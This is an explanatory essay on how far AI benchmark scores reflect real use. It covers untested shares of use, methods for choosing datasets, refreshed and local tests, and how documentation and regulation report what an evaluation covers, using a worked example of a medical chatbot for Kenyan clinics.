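Weighting needs a score for every kind of case. The company's original evaluation included no cases involving other languages or recent events, which together make up half of use. The tested half contributes 0.2 × 92 + 0.3 × 70, or 39.4 points, to A's score in use. That score could therefore be anywhere from 39.4, if A failed every case in the untested half, to 89.4, if it got them all right. More exam questions wouldn't narrow this range, because its width is the untested share of use.

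The company may know enough to rule out the extremes. If it assumes that A would average between 50 and 80 on the untested half, the range narrows to between 64.4 and 79.4. It needs some evidence for that assumption, such as results for similar models in the same languages.

| Assumption about the untested half | Model A in use | Model B in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 to 89.4 | 40.6 to 90.6 |
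| Average score between 50 and 80 | 64.4 to 79.4 | 65.6 to 80.6 |
| Same average as the tested half | 78.8 | 81.2 |
| **True score in use** | **70.4** | **75.8** |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so they can't show which model is better. The tested half puts B 1.2 points ahead in the overall score, so A can win only if it beats B by more than 2.4 points on average in the untested half. Whether it does is a more manageable question for the company, since someone who knows how the two models were trained might have an opinion about it.

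Evaluators often drop the untested kinds of cases and rescale the other weights to add up to 1. This implicitly assumes that the model does as well on the untested cases as on the tested ones. Here it correctly puts B ahead but overstates A's score by 8.4 points.

Any single figure for performance in use implies a score for the cases nobody tested. A reader who takes A's original score of 87.6 as its score in use is assuming that A would average 96.4 on other languages and recent events, which is higher than its score on exam questions. The existing results are compatible with any score from 0 to 100 on those untested cases. Using a statistical model to predict the score from other benchmarks also requires assuming that the relationship between benchmarks holds in the untested setting.

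Testing a few cases is usually better than assuming a range of scores. If the company had already measured the other two settings precisely, it could estimate A's score in use to within about 5 points by testing just 50 items in each of the two missing settings. That is a narrower range than it got by assuming an average between 50 and 80.

### Choosing varied datasets from a pool

Some evaluators have the opposite problem, with hundreds of suitable datasets and no budget to run them all. They can try to pick a few that differ from one another by describing each dataset with a list of numbers, called features, such as its size or how unevenly its cases are divided between classes. They can also run a few very simple models on each dataset and use the error rates as features. The features serve as coordinates, so datasets with similar features are close together.

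Clustering divides the map into groups and takes the dataset nearest the centre of each, so it tends to select typical datasets. Farthest-first selection starts with the dataset farthest from the average, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest already chosen neighbour, which tends to select extremes. Suppose four datasets have the values 1, 2, 3 and 14 on a single feature. Clustering them into two groups would select 2 and 14. Farthest-first would select 14, then 1, and then 3 if there were room for a third.

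When selecting two datasets, both methods include the one at 14, although it makes up only a quarter of the pool. For the average score to reflect actual use, an evaluator still has to weight each chosen dataset by the share of use it represents.

#### Comparing selection with random choice

*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) tested whether these selection methods beat choosing datasets at random. It used published results for 35 time series classifiers, 31 language models that turn text into numbers, and 9 recommender systems. Each of 200 trials took a random 80% of the datasets, selected between 2 and 20 of them, and compared the resulting ranking of models with the ranking on the full pool. The selection methods used only the datasets' features, never the models' results on them.

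The table averages the results over all subset sizes. The correlation is between the two rankings, and the rank error is how far a model's average rank moved.

| Field | Datasets in pool | Correlation: random choice | Correlation: farthest-first | Rank error: random choice | Rank error: best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 112 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.43 (farthest-first) |
| Language | 57 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 1.17 (clustering) |
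| Recommender systems | 30 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.48 (clustering) |

For time series, the best method needed five datasets to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking, but random choice did nearly as well on average and needs no features. For recommender systems, random choice had the highest correlation. Clustering reduced the rank error by about 0.05 places, which is statistically significant over 200 trials but too small to matter to most users.

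The comparison also slightly overstates how well the selection methods work, because Gusev and Zaytsev report each one with whichever set of features worked best. A user with a new pool wouldn't know in advance which features to use. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the best model is ranked first. In language, farthest-first scored 0.44 to 0.48 on mean reciprocal rank, a measure that rewards putting the right model at the top, while random choice scored 0.64.

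To work well, dataset selection needs features that reflect what makes models succeed or fail. Gusev and Zaytsev tested this with simulated data. When the features captured what determined the rankings, farthest-first selection cut the average rank error from 2.1 places to 1.1. When the features were mostly noise, the error fell only from 2.2 to 2.1. The features used for recommender systems, such as the number of users and how unevenly ratings are spread among items, apparently don't capture what makes one recommender outperform another.

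They also prove a guarantee for farthest-first. If it selects $t$ datasets described by $p$ features, and $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between any two datasets, then no dataset is farther from its nearest selected one than

$$\frac{2\Delta}{t^{1/p}-1}$$

No distance can exceed $\Delta$, so the guarantee is informative only if $t$ is greater than $3^p$. This requires more than nine datasets for two features, and more than 387 million for the 18 features used for recommender systems. The method can still work with many features if the datasets differ in only a few ways, but the guarantee doesn't explain why five datasets were enough for time series.

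#### Collections chosen for disagreement

Other researchers have used models' results to choose datasets. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 methods on more than 300 tabular datasets and selects two subsets of 45. On the first, the methods rank much as they do on the whole collection, so it can serve as a substitute that requires less computation. The second contains datasets that clearly favour either neural networks or decision-tree methods, and researchers can use it to check whether a change to a neural network fixes its weaknesses. An average score on this second subset would be a poor estimate of ordinary performance.

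Simson and colleagues also looked for scenarios with differing results when they assembled FairGround's smaller collections. For each of the 136 scenarios, they recorded how much each fairness intervention changed accuracy and fairness. Their algorithm starts with the scenario whose results are least correlated with those of all the others. It then repeatedly adds the one least correlated, on average, with those already chosen, taking at most one scenario from each dataset. Stopping after five scenarios gives one collection, and stopping when no remaining scenario has an average correlation below zero gives another, with 22.

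The five datasets cover public health insurance, heart disease, mortgages, police stops in New York and employment. In a similar collection of five openly licensed datasets, all seven interventions came first at least once on one of two fairness measures. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven never came first. A researcher who used only those three datasets might have dismissed some interventions that work well elsewhere. But the algorithm had picked the openly licensed datasets using these same results, so the contrast partly reflects how it chose them.

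Datasets that produce varied results can still come from a small number of sources. FairGround counts different versions of a dataset separately, and 14 of the 22 scenarios come from only four sources: folktables, COMPAS, German Credit and a dataset on crime in American communities. Simson and colleagues also made collections in which no two datasets come from the same country. The largest has ten datasets, including one that is synthetic and one with participants from around the world, but none specifically from Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

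#### A faithful subset of a biased pool

Gusev and Zaytsev judge a subset by how well it reproduces the full pool's ranking. If the pool doesn't match the intended use, a perfect subset will reproduce that bias too. The error of a subset is

$$(\text{subset score} - \text{pool score}) + (\text{pool score} - \text{score in use})$$

and a good selection method shrinks only the first bracket.

Suppose a pool has 80 datasets of exam questions and 20 of long documents, and models A and B score on each type as before. On the full pool, A leads by 87.6 to 84.4. A subset of four exam datasets and one long-document dataset gives the same scores, so it meets this standard perfectly, but relying on it would lead the company to choose the wrong model. On a subset with one dataset of each type, B would lead by 82 to 81. That subset would fail the standard because it reverses the pool's ranking, even though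 B is the model that does better in use.

Small subsets can still be useful. Shchur and colleagues offer a 20-task version of their benchmark that ranks models much like the full 100 tasks do, which may be enough for a developer who wants a quick check after each change to a model. But no method of choosing a subset can add kinds of cases that the full pool lacks.

### Adding new material

#### Datasets that span sites and years

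One way to widen a pool is to collect data from many places or periods and reserve some of those places or periods for testing. *WILDS* (2020) assembles ten such datasets, covering tumour detection in different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different cameras, and satellite images from different regions and years. Its wildlife dataset has 323,847 photographs of 182 animal species, according to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025). The photo locations differ in background, lighting, vegetation and camera angle.

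If researchers divided such photographs at random, pictures from the same camera would end up in both the training and the test data. A model could then do well by learning that a certain clearing usually has deer. Testing on new cameras removes that shortcut. On all ten *WILDS* datasets, models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on data from outside the training distribution than from within it. Existing methods for handling such differences didn't close the gap.

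A park that will keep the same cameras for years should care more about a model's performance at familiar locations than about its lower score at new ones. If a model were right on 90% of photographs from familiar cameras and 70% from new ones, and a quarter of the photographs came from new cameras, it would be right on 85% overall.

#### Refreshed benchmarks

Benchmark makers can also replace old items regularly, which helps with contamination and outdated answers. The effect on coverage depends on where the new items come from. For example, the rebuilt ImageNet test set followed the original collection process, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

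Keren and colleagues changed how they built their customer-service tasks by starting from sequences of actions. From 2,000 candidate sequences for each business, their software chose 50 for the airline and 114 each for the shop and the telephone company. When it grouped similar sequences, it counted replacing one kind of flight search with another as a smaller change than replacing a search with a cancellation. The average difference between two tasks' sequences was up to 124% larger than in the original benchmark.

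Because the process is automatic, it can be repeated whenever models master the current tasks. But a language model was used to select plausible sequences, and nobody compared them with customers' requests. The new tasks cover more of what the software can do, but they may not better reflect how it is typically used.

Refreshing a benchmark's datasets does not always change how models rank. Shchur and colleagues removed the ten tasks in their benchmark that overlapped with at least one model's reported training data, and the ranking of the remaining models stayed the same. They had to exclude one model because it had trained on so much of the benchmark. They also point out that nothing prevents developers from training on new public datasets once they are released.

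#### Samples of real usage

Sampling test cases from real use produces roughly the right mix without anyone having to list the types of case. This can change the results a lot. GPT-5.5 scored about 29 points lower on TerminalWorld, which uses tasks drawn from developers' recordings, than on Terminal-Bench, which uses tasks written by experts, although the recorded tasks were also chosen to be longer.

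A usage sample contains too few rare cases to measure performance on them well. RealClawBench has 281 items, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, and a kind of request that makes up 1% of use would appear about three times. Three items are far too few if mistakes on some of those requests could destroy someone's files. The evaluator should collect more requests of that kind, report their score separately, and give it a weight of 1% in the overall average.

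#### Local tests

Deployers can test a system on their own cases. Michigan Medicine did this with Epic's first sepsis model and measured an AUC of 0.63, well below the developer's figure. A local test also shows how many of the hospital's alarms would be false, which no outside benchmark can show.

Small deployers may not have enough cases. If an alarm catches 60% of sepsis patients, a hospital needs about 92 sepsis patients to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. Finding that many would take about 1,400 encounters at the Oregon health system's sepsis rate and about 5,100 at MetroHealth's much lower rate. A small hospital might do better to pool its records with those of similar hospitals nearby, which would give it a large enough sample, though one that matches its own patients somewhat less closely.

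Local data can be a convenience sample too. If staff test only on patients with complete records, they leave out people who arrived unconscious or died quickly, for whom a warning may matter most.

### Privacy, labelling and comparability

Real messages and medical records contain personal details, and the people in them rarely agreed to have their data used in a test. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey in which only 5 of 100 papers introducing datasets about people mentioned an ethics review. Keeping the data private protects those people but also prevents outsiders from checking the test.

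Removing sensitive cases can distort a test's mix of questions. If a company deletes every message that mentions an illness, its test will contain no health questions even though customers keep asking them. The company could record the share of each type of message before deleting any, then have staff write substitutes for the missing ones. The substitutes will probably be tidier than the originals, as the doctors' descriptions were in the chatbot trial, but using them is better than giving health questions no weight.

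Someone also has to decide what counts as a right answer to each item. If an expert needs ten minutes per item, 1,000 items take about 167 hours, and items about recent events need checking again before each use. The time this takes is a strong reason to spread a small number of items over many kinds of case. It also makes exam questions attractive, because they already come with answers.

Changing a test makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. Longjohn and colleagues describe how this happened by accident with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements that researchers have used for decades. Several versions with different values were in circulation, so results in different papers may not be comparable. Makers of refreshed benchmarks can reduce this problem by numbering their versions.

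They could also run one older model on both versions to see how much harder the new test is. But if that model falls from 80 to 72, other models may not lose the same 8 points, since models A and B lose very different amounts when the mix changes. Rerunning every model on the new version is safer, if the old models are still available.

### Diversity and stable rankings

The more varied a benchmark's tasks are, the more its overall ranking can change for seemingly trivial reasons. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) measured this in seven benchmarks that average models' scores and eleven that rank models by win rate. Its measure of diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order, and close to 1 if the orders look random. Its measure of sensitivity is the largest share of model pairs that swap places after a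 change that should be irrelevant.

For benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change is to replace some of a task's labels with random ones, which pulls all the models' scores on that task closer together without changing how the models rank on it. Across these benchmarks, diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs that can swap | Largest move by one model |
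|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% of the table |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% of the table |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% of the table |

These are worst cases, in which an algorithm searches for the most disruptive changes and may randomise up to 99% of a task's labels, or slightly more in some benchmarks. When the algorithm had to keep at least half of the labels unchanged, 13% of pairs on OpenLLM could still swap. OpenLLM's figures also come from only the top 100 of thousands of models. Those 100 are probably close in ability, so small differences would be enough to reorder them.

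For benchmarks that use win rates, the irrelevant change is adding other models. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models are compared on nine tasks, and models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. Adding a fourth model that beats model 1 on three tasks and never beats model 2 puts model 2 ahead by 19 wins to 16, although the results between models 1 and 2 haven't changed. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was weaker for these benchmarks, at 0.61, perhaps because the researchers had to estimate some missing scores.

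The trade-off is less discouraging for someone with a particular use in mind. Randomising half of a task's labels halves every gap between models on that task, which has the same effect on the overall ranking as halving the task's weight. If the company gives exam questions and long documents equal weight, B beats A by 82 to 81. Randomising half of the labels on the long documents cuts B's lead there from 8 points to 4, which is less than A's 6-point lead on exam questions, so A comes first. Zhang and Hardt call such a change irrelevant because it doesn't change how the models rank on each task. But a company that knows how often its users submit long documents has a good reason to prefer one weight to another.

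A ranking based on varied tasks is therefore unstable mainly when the weights are arbitrary, and arbitrary weights can also be abused. With only these two settings, A wins whenever exam questions get more than 57% of the weight, so anyone who can set the weights after seeing the scores can choose the winner. Evaluators should decide what share of use each setting represents before they run the models.

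## Reporting what an evaluation does not cover

Suppose a developer states that its chatbot "answers 88% of medical questions correctly", and a group of clinics in Kenya is thinking of offering it to patients. The clinics know that 60% of their patients' messages are in English and 40% in Swahili, but only the developer knows which questions it tested. To judge the claim, the clinics need the developer to tell them:

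- what use it had in mind, and which version of the system it tested
- which datasets it considered, and why it kept or dropped each one
- where and when the cases in each dataset came from
- which groups of people and which languages they include
- the score on each dataset, with its margin of error
- how much of the intended use no test case represents

All of this can fit in a paragraph:

> In June 2026, version 3 of the chatbot answered 88% of 2,000 English multiple-choice medical questions correctly. It scored 92% on the 1,400 from US licensing exams (2015–2021), 80% on the 500 from Indian medical entrance exams (2012–2020), and 72%, give or take 9 points, on the 100 based on messages that American adults sent to a health website in 2019. We intend the chatbot for patients at clinics in Kenya. We tested no questions from Kenya and none in Swahili, the language of 40% of the clinics'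 messages. We considered 300 questions from Kenyan clinics but dropped them, before running the chatbot on them, because doctors would have had to grade the answers.

The 88% is still correct, but it now describes a test made up mostly of exam questions. Only 5% of the questions on the test came from patients, and the chatbot did worst on those.

The last sentence of the paragraph gives the clinics information they could not work out from the scores. Dropping the Kenyan questions after seeing a poor result would have been cherry-picking. The developer dropped them to save doctors' time, which is more innocent, but this still removed the most relevant cases. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of this pressure in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), because evaluators who decide to automate grading may drift towards whatever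 software can easily score.

A developer whose model has thousands of uses can't state how much of each use is untested. But it can publish what its tests contain and the score on each part, so that a clinic using the model can compare the test contents with its own messages.

### Four reporting instruments

Researchers have designed standard documents for reporting this kind of information. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's makers answer questions about how they built it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and test results. The checklist by Bean and colleagues for people who build language-model benchmarks includes four items on reused data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the 29 STANDING Together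 recommendations for health data, to which more than 350 people in 58 countries contributed.

| Instrument | Who fills it in | What they state about coverage | What a reader may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | A dataset's makers | The larger set the data came from, whether the sample represents it, and when they collected it | How well the data match a particular use |
| Model cards | A model's developer | Intended uses, the test datasets and the reasons for choosing them, results by group | Which datasets the developer dropped |
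| Reuse items in the checklist | A benchmark's makers | Which older data they adapted, its limitations, what they changed, and how scores on the old and new versions compare | How well the benchmark matches a particular use |
| STANDING Together | Makers and users of health datasets | Origin, dates, missing groups, fit with the intended patients, results by group | How much of the intended use nobody tested |

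The makers of a dataset can say where it came from, but they can't foresee all its later uses. STANDING Together therefore has 18 recommendations for dataset makers and 11 for users. Makers should describe, for example, whether they collected data in only one region or used questionnaires in only some languages. Users should report how the dataset's purpose differs from their own, and what follows from the difference. In the chatbot example, examiners wrote most of the questions to decide who may study or practise medicine, so the questions are probably more complete and precise than a worried patient's message.

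Alderman and colleagues want a short written answer to each recommendation instead of a yes or no. They also want people to treat missing information as a limitation in itself. If nobody knows which groups a dataset includes, the documentation should record that.

The checklist items on data reuse matter because more than two in five language-model benchmarks contain data from older ones. The most informative item is probably the comparison of scores on the old and new versions of a benchmark. If the makers of the new version run the same models on both, readers can see whether the revision changed anything besides the difficulty. Bean and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers publish the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item they skipped.

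None of the four instruments has an item for reporting what share of the intended use is missing from the test cases. A model card or a STANDING Together report can name a missing group, but a lack of Swahili test cases, for example, matters much more to a clinic where 40% of messages are in Swahili than to one where 2% are.

Readers also need to know exactly which test produced a score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. It traces the score to one part of a version called MATH-500, in results published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A reader who sees only "MATH" could easily assume the score covers the whole benchmark.

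### Duties and advice

In the European Union, Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, with an exception for some open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice to help providers comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. Following it is not conclusive proof that a provider has met its legal duties.

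Providers that sign the Code commit to recording a set list of facts about each model. The transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a form for this. Providers use about 200 words to describe either the uses they intend or the ones they restrict, and tick boxes for the sources of their training, testing and validation data. A tick beside "publicly available datasets" would be accurate for both American exams and Kenyan clinic records, so the clinics couldn't tell from that item alone which was used.

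The form also specifies who receives each answer. Companies that build products on the model get the two items above without asking, while regulators get them on request. If a company needs more information to understand the model's limitations, signatories commit to supplying it, normally within 14 days. That could be the most useful provision for a company building a medical chatbot, because the company can ask which languages and patients the tests included. Patients and independent researchers have no similar way to request information, since signatories agree only to consider making it public.

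For models with systemic risk, the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closer to addressing coverage. Signatories commit to evaluations with external validity, which the chapter suggests, but does not require, they demonstrate by documenting how varied the test setting is and how it differs from the real world. They also commit to giving the EU's AI Office a detailed description of their evaluations if it asks, but they only have to publish a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The chapter is about evaluations of systemic risks, so it might not apply at all to a test of how well a chatbot answers patients.

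In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST released draft practices for benchmark evaluations of language models, including a section on analysing and reporting results, and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalise beyond a benchmark's scope. On that advice, the developer should not have written "medical questions" when it meant exam questions in English.

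The draft's main audience is technical staff at organisations that run evaluations. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) urges NIST to also acknowledge non-technical readers, because insurers and certification bodies increasingly rely on the results. In August 2026 NIST sought comments on another draft, which sets out a four-stage method for designing evaluations around an organisation's own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This method could help the clinics run their own test, whatever the developer reports.

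The International Network, whose ten members include Kenya, the United States and the European Union, published its guidance in July 2026 and still cited NIST's January draft. The guidance advises evaluators to state the scope of what they measure and "acknowledge any excluded aspects", almost the same words as in Bean and colleagues' checklist. It also advises them to record what each candidate benchmark claims to measure and how accurate that claim is. An evaluator who kept such a record could easily publish a list of the datasets they considered and dropped. But the guidance does not cover how to interpret results, which is where the clinics need the most help.

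STANDING Together is also voluntary, although a regulator or funder could require it. The rules for medical devices are already stricter, because regulators usually require applicants to specify which patients a device is for. The maker of a chatbot that counts as a medical device would therefore have to name a population, and a reader could check the test data against it.

### How much evaluators disclose

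Reuel and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how often this kind of documentation is filled in. They combined public records of about 102,000 results, for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and checked each benchmark against 28 fields, including its goals, intended uses and known limitations. The median benchmark had three of the 28 fields filled in (10.7%). The fields for the score were almost always complete, but those that would help a reader interpret it were mostly empty.

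That figure probably makes benchmark builders look worse than they are. Many of the fields come from summaries that software generates from a benchmark's paper and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching summary, so the median benchmark probably lacks one. Its makers may have described its limitations carefully in a paper that the software never processed. Still, anyone who looks up a score in these records usually won't find the limitations beside it.

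The same study found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting that another evaluator would need to repeat the test. Both the developer and an outside evaluator reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, the developers gave none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of them on average. These figures cover only the settings needed to repeat a test. A developer could publish every setting and still not disclose limits on what the test covers, such as all the questions being in English.

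Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers. Of these, 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, but only 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. All 445 had passed peer review at leading conferences, so benchmarks that companies release without review may do worse. Alderman and colleagues report a similar gap in health datasets, which record patients' demographic attributes too poorly for users to assess how well each group is represented.

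It is harder to tell whether fuller documents change what readers conclude. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists while developing their system, and most of the feedback was positive. One policy specialist called the time it saved "huge". But people can like a document, and read it faster, without drawing better conclusions from it. A stronger test would give one group of readers only the 88% figure and another the full paragraph, then ask both how often the chatbot would be right at the Kenyan clinics. Reuel and colleagues plan further user studies but have not yet reported a comparison like this.

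### Three facts to put first

Readers may skip a long list of limitations. The policy specialists in those interviews had little time for technical detail and wanted a clear takeaway, so Reuel and colleagues created a short default view with three fixed entries for each benchmark: what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use. A developer can present a claim the same way, starting with the facts that would most change the reader's conclusion and putting the rest in a longer document.

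For the Kenyan clinics, three facts matter most: the score on the cases most like theirs, the share of their messages that nobody tested, and where the similar cases came from. The table shows how the clinics' estimate changes as they learn each fact. The estimates ignore the margin of error.

| What the clinics know | Accuracy they could expect in use |
|---|---|
| The headline score | 88% |
| The score on patients' messages was 72% | 72% |
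| Nobody tested Swahili, which is 40% of their messages | 43% to 83% |
| The patients' messages came from Americans in 2019 | Uncertain; 36% to 76% if the chatbot gets 60% of Kenyan patients' English messages right |

The low end of the range in the third row is the score if the chatbot gets no Swahili messages right, and the high end is the score if it gets all of them right. Even the high end is below the headline score. The fourth fact in the table adds no new number, but it means the 72% may not apply to the clinics' English-speaking patients either.

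Most other disclosures would matter much less to them. If 20 of the American exam questions had wrong reference answers, correcting them would change the headline score by at most 1 point and leave the other figures in the table unchanged. The licence terms would not affect any of the figures. Anyone auditing the test would still need these details, so the developer should publish them, but in a separate list and less prominently than the absence of Swahili.

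A different decision may require different facts. If the clinics had already decided to offer a chatbot and were choosing between two, they would care less about the exact accuracy of either. They would want to know both chatbots' scores on patients' messages and whether either developer had picked its datasets after seeing the results.

Even if an advertisement has room for only one sentence, the developer could write, "Our system scored 88% on English medical questions, mostly from exams, and 72% on 100 questions from American patients, but it has not been tested in Swahili or on patients in Kenya."
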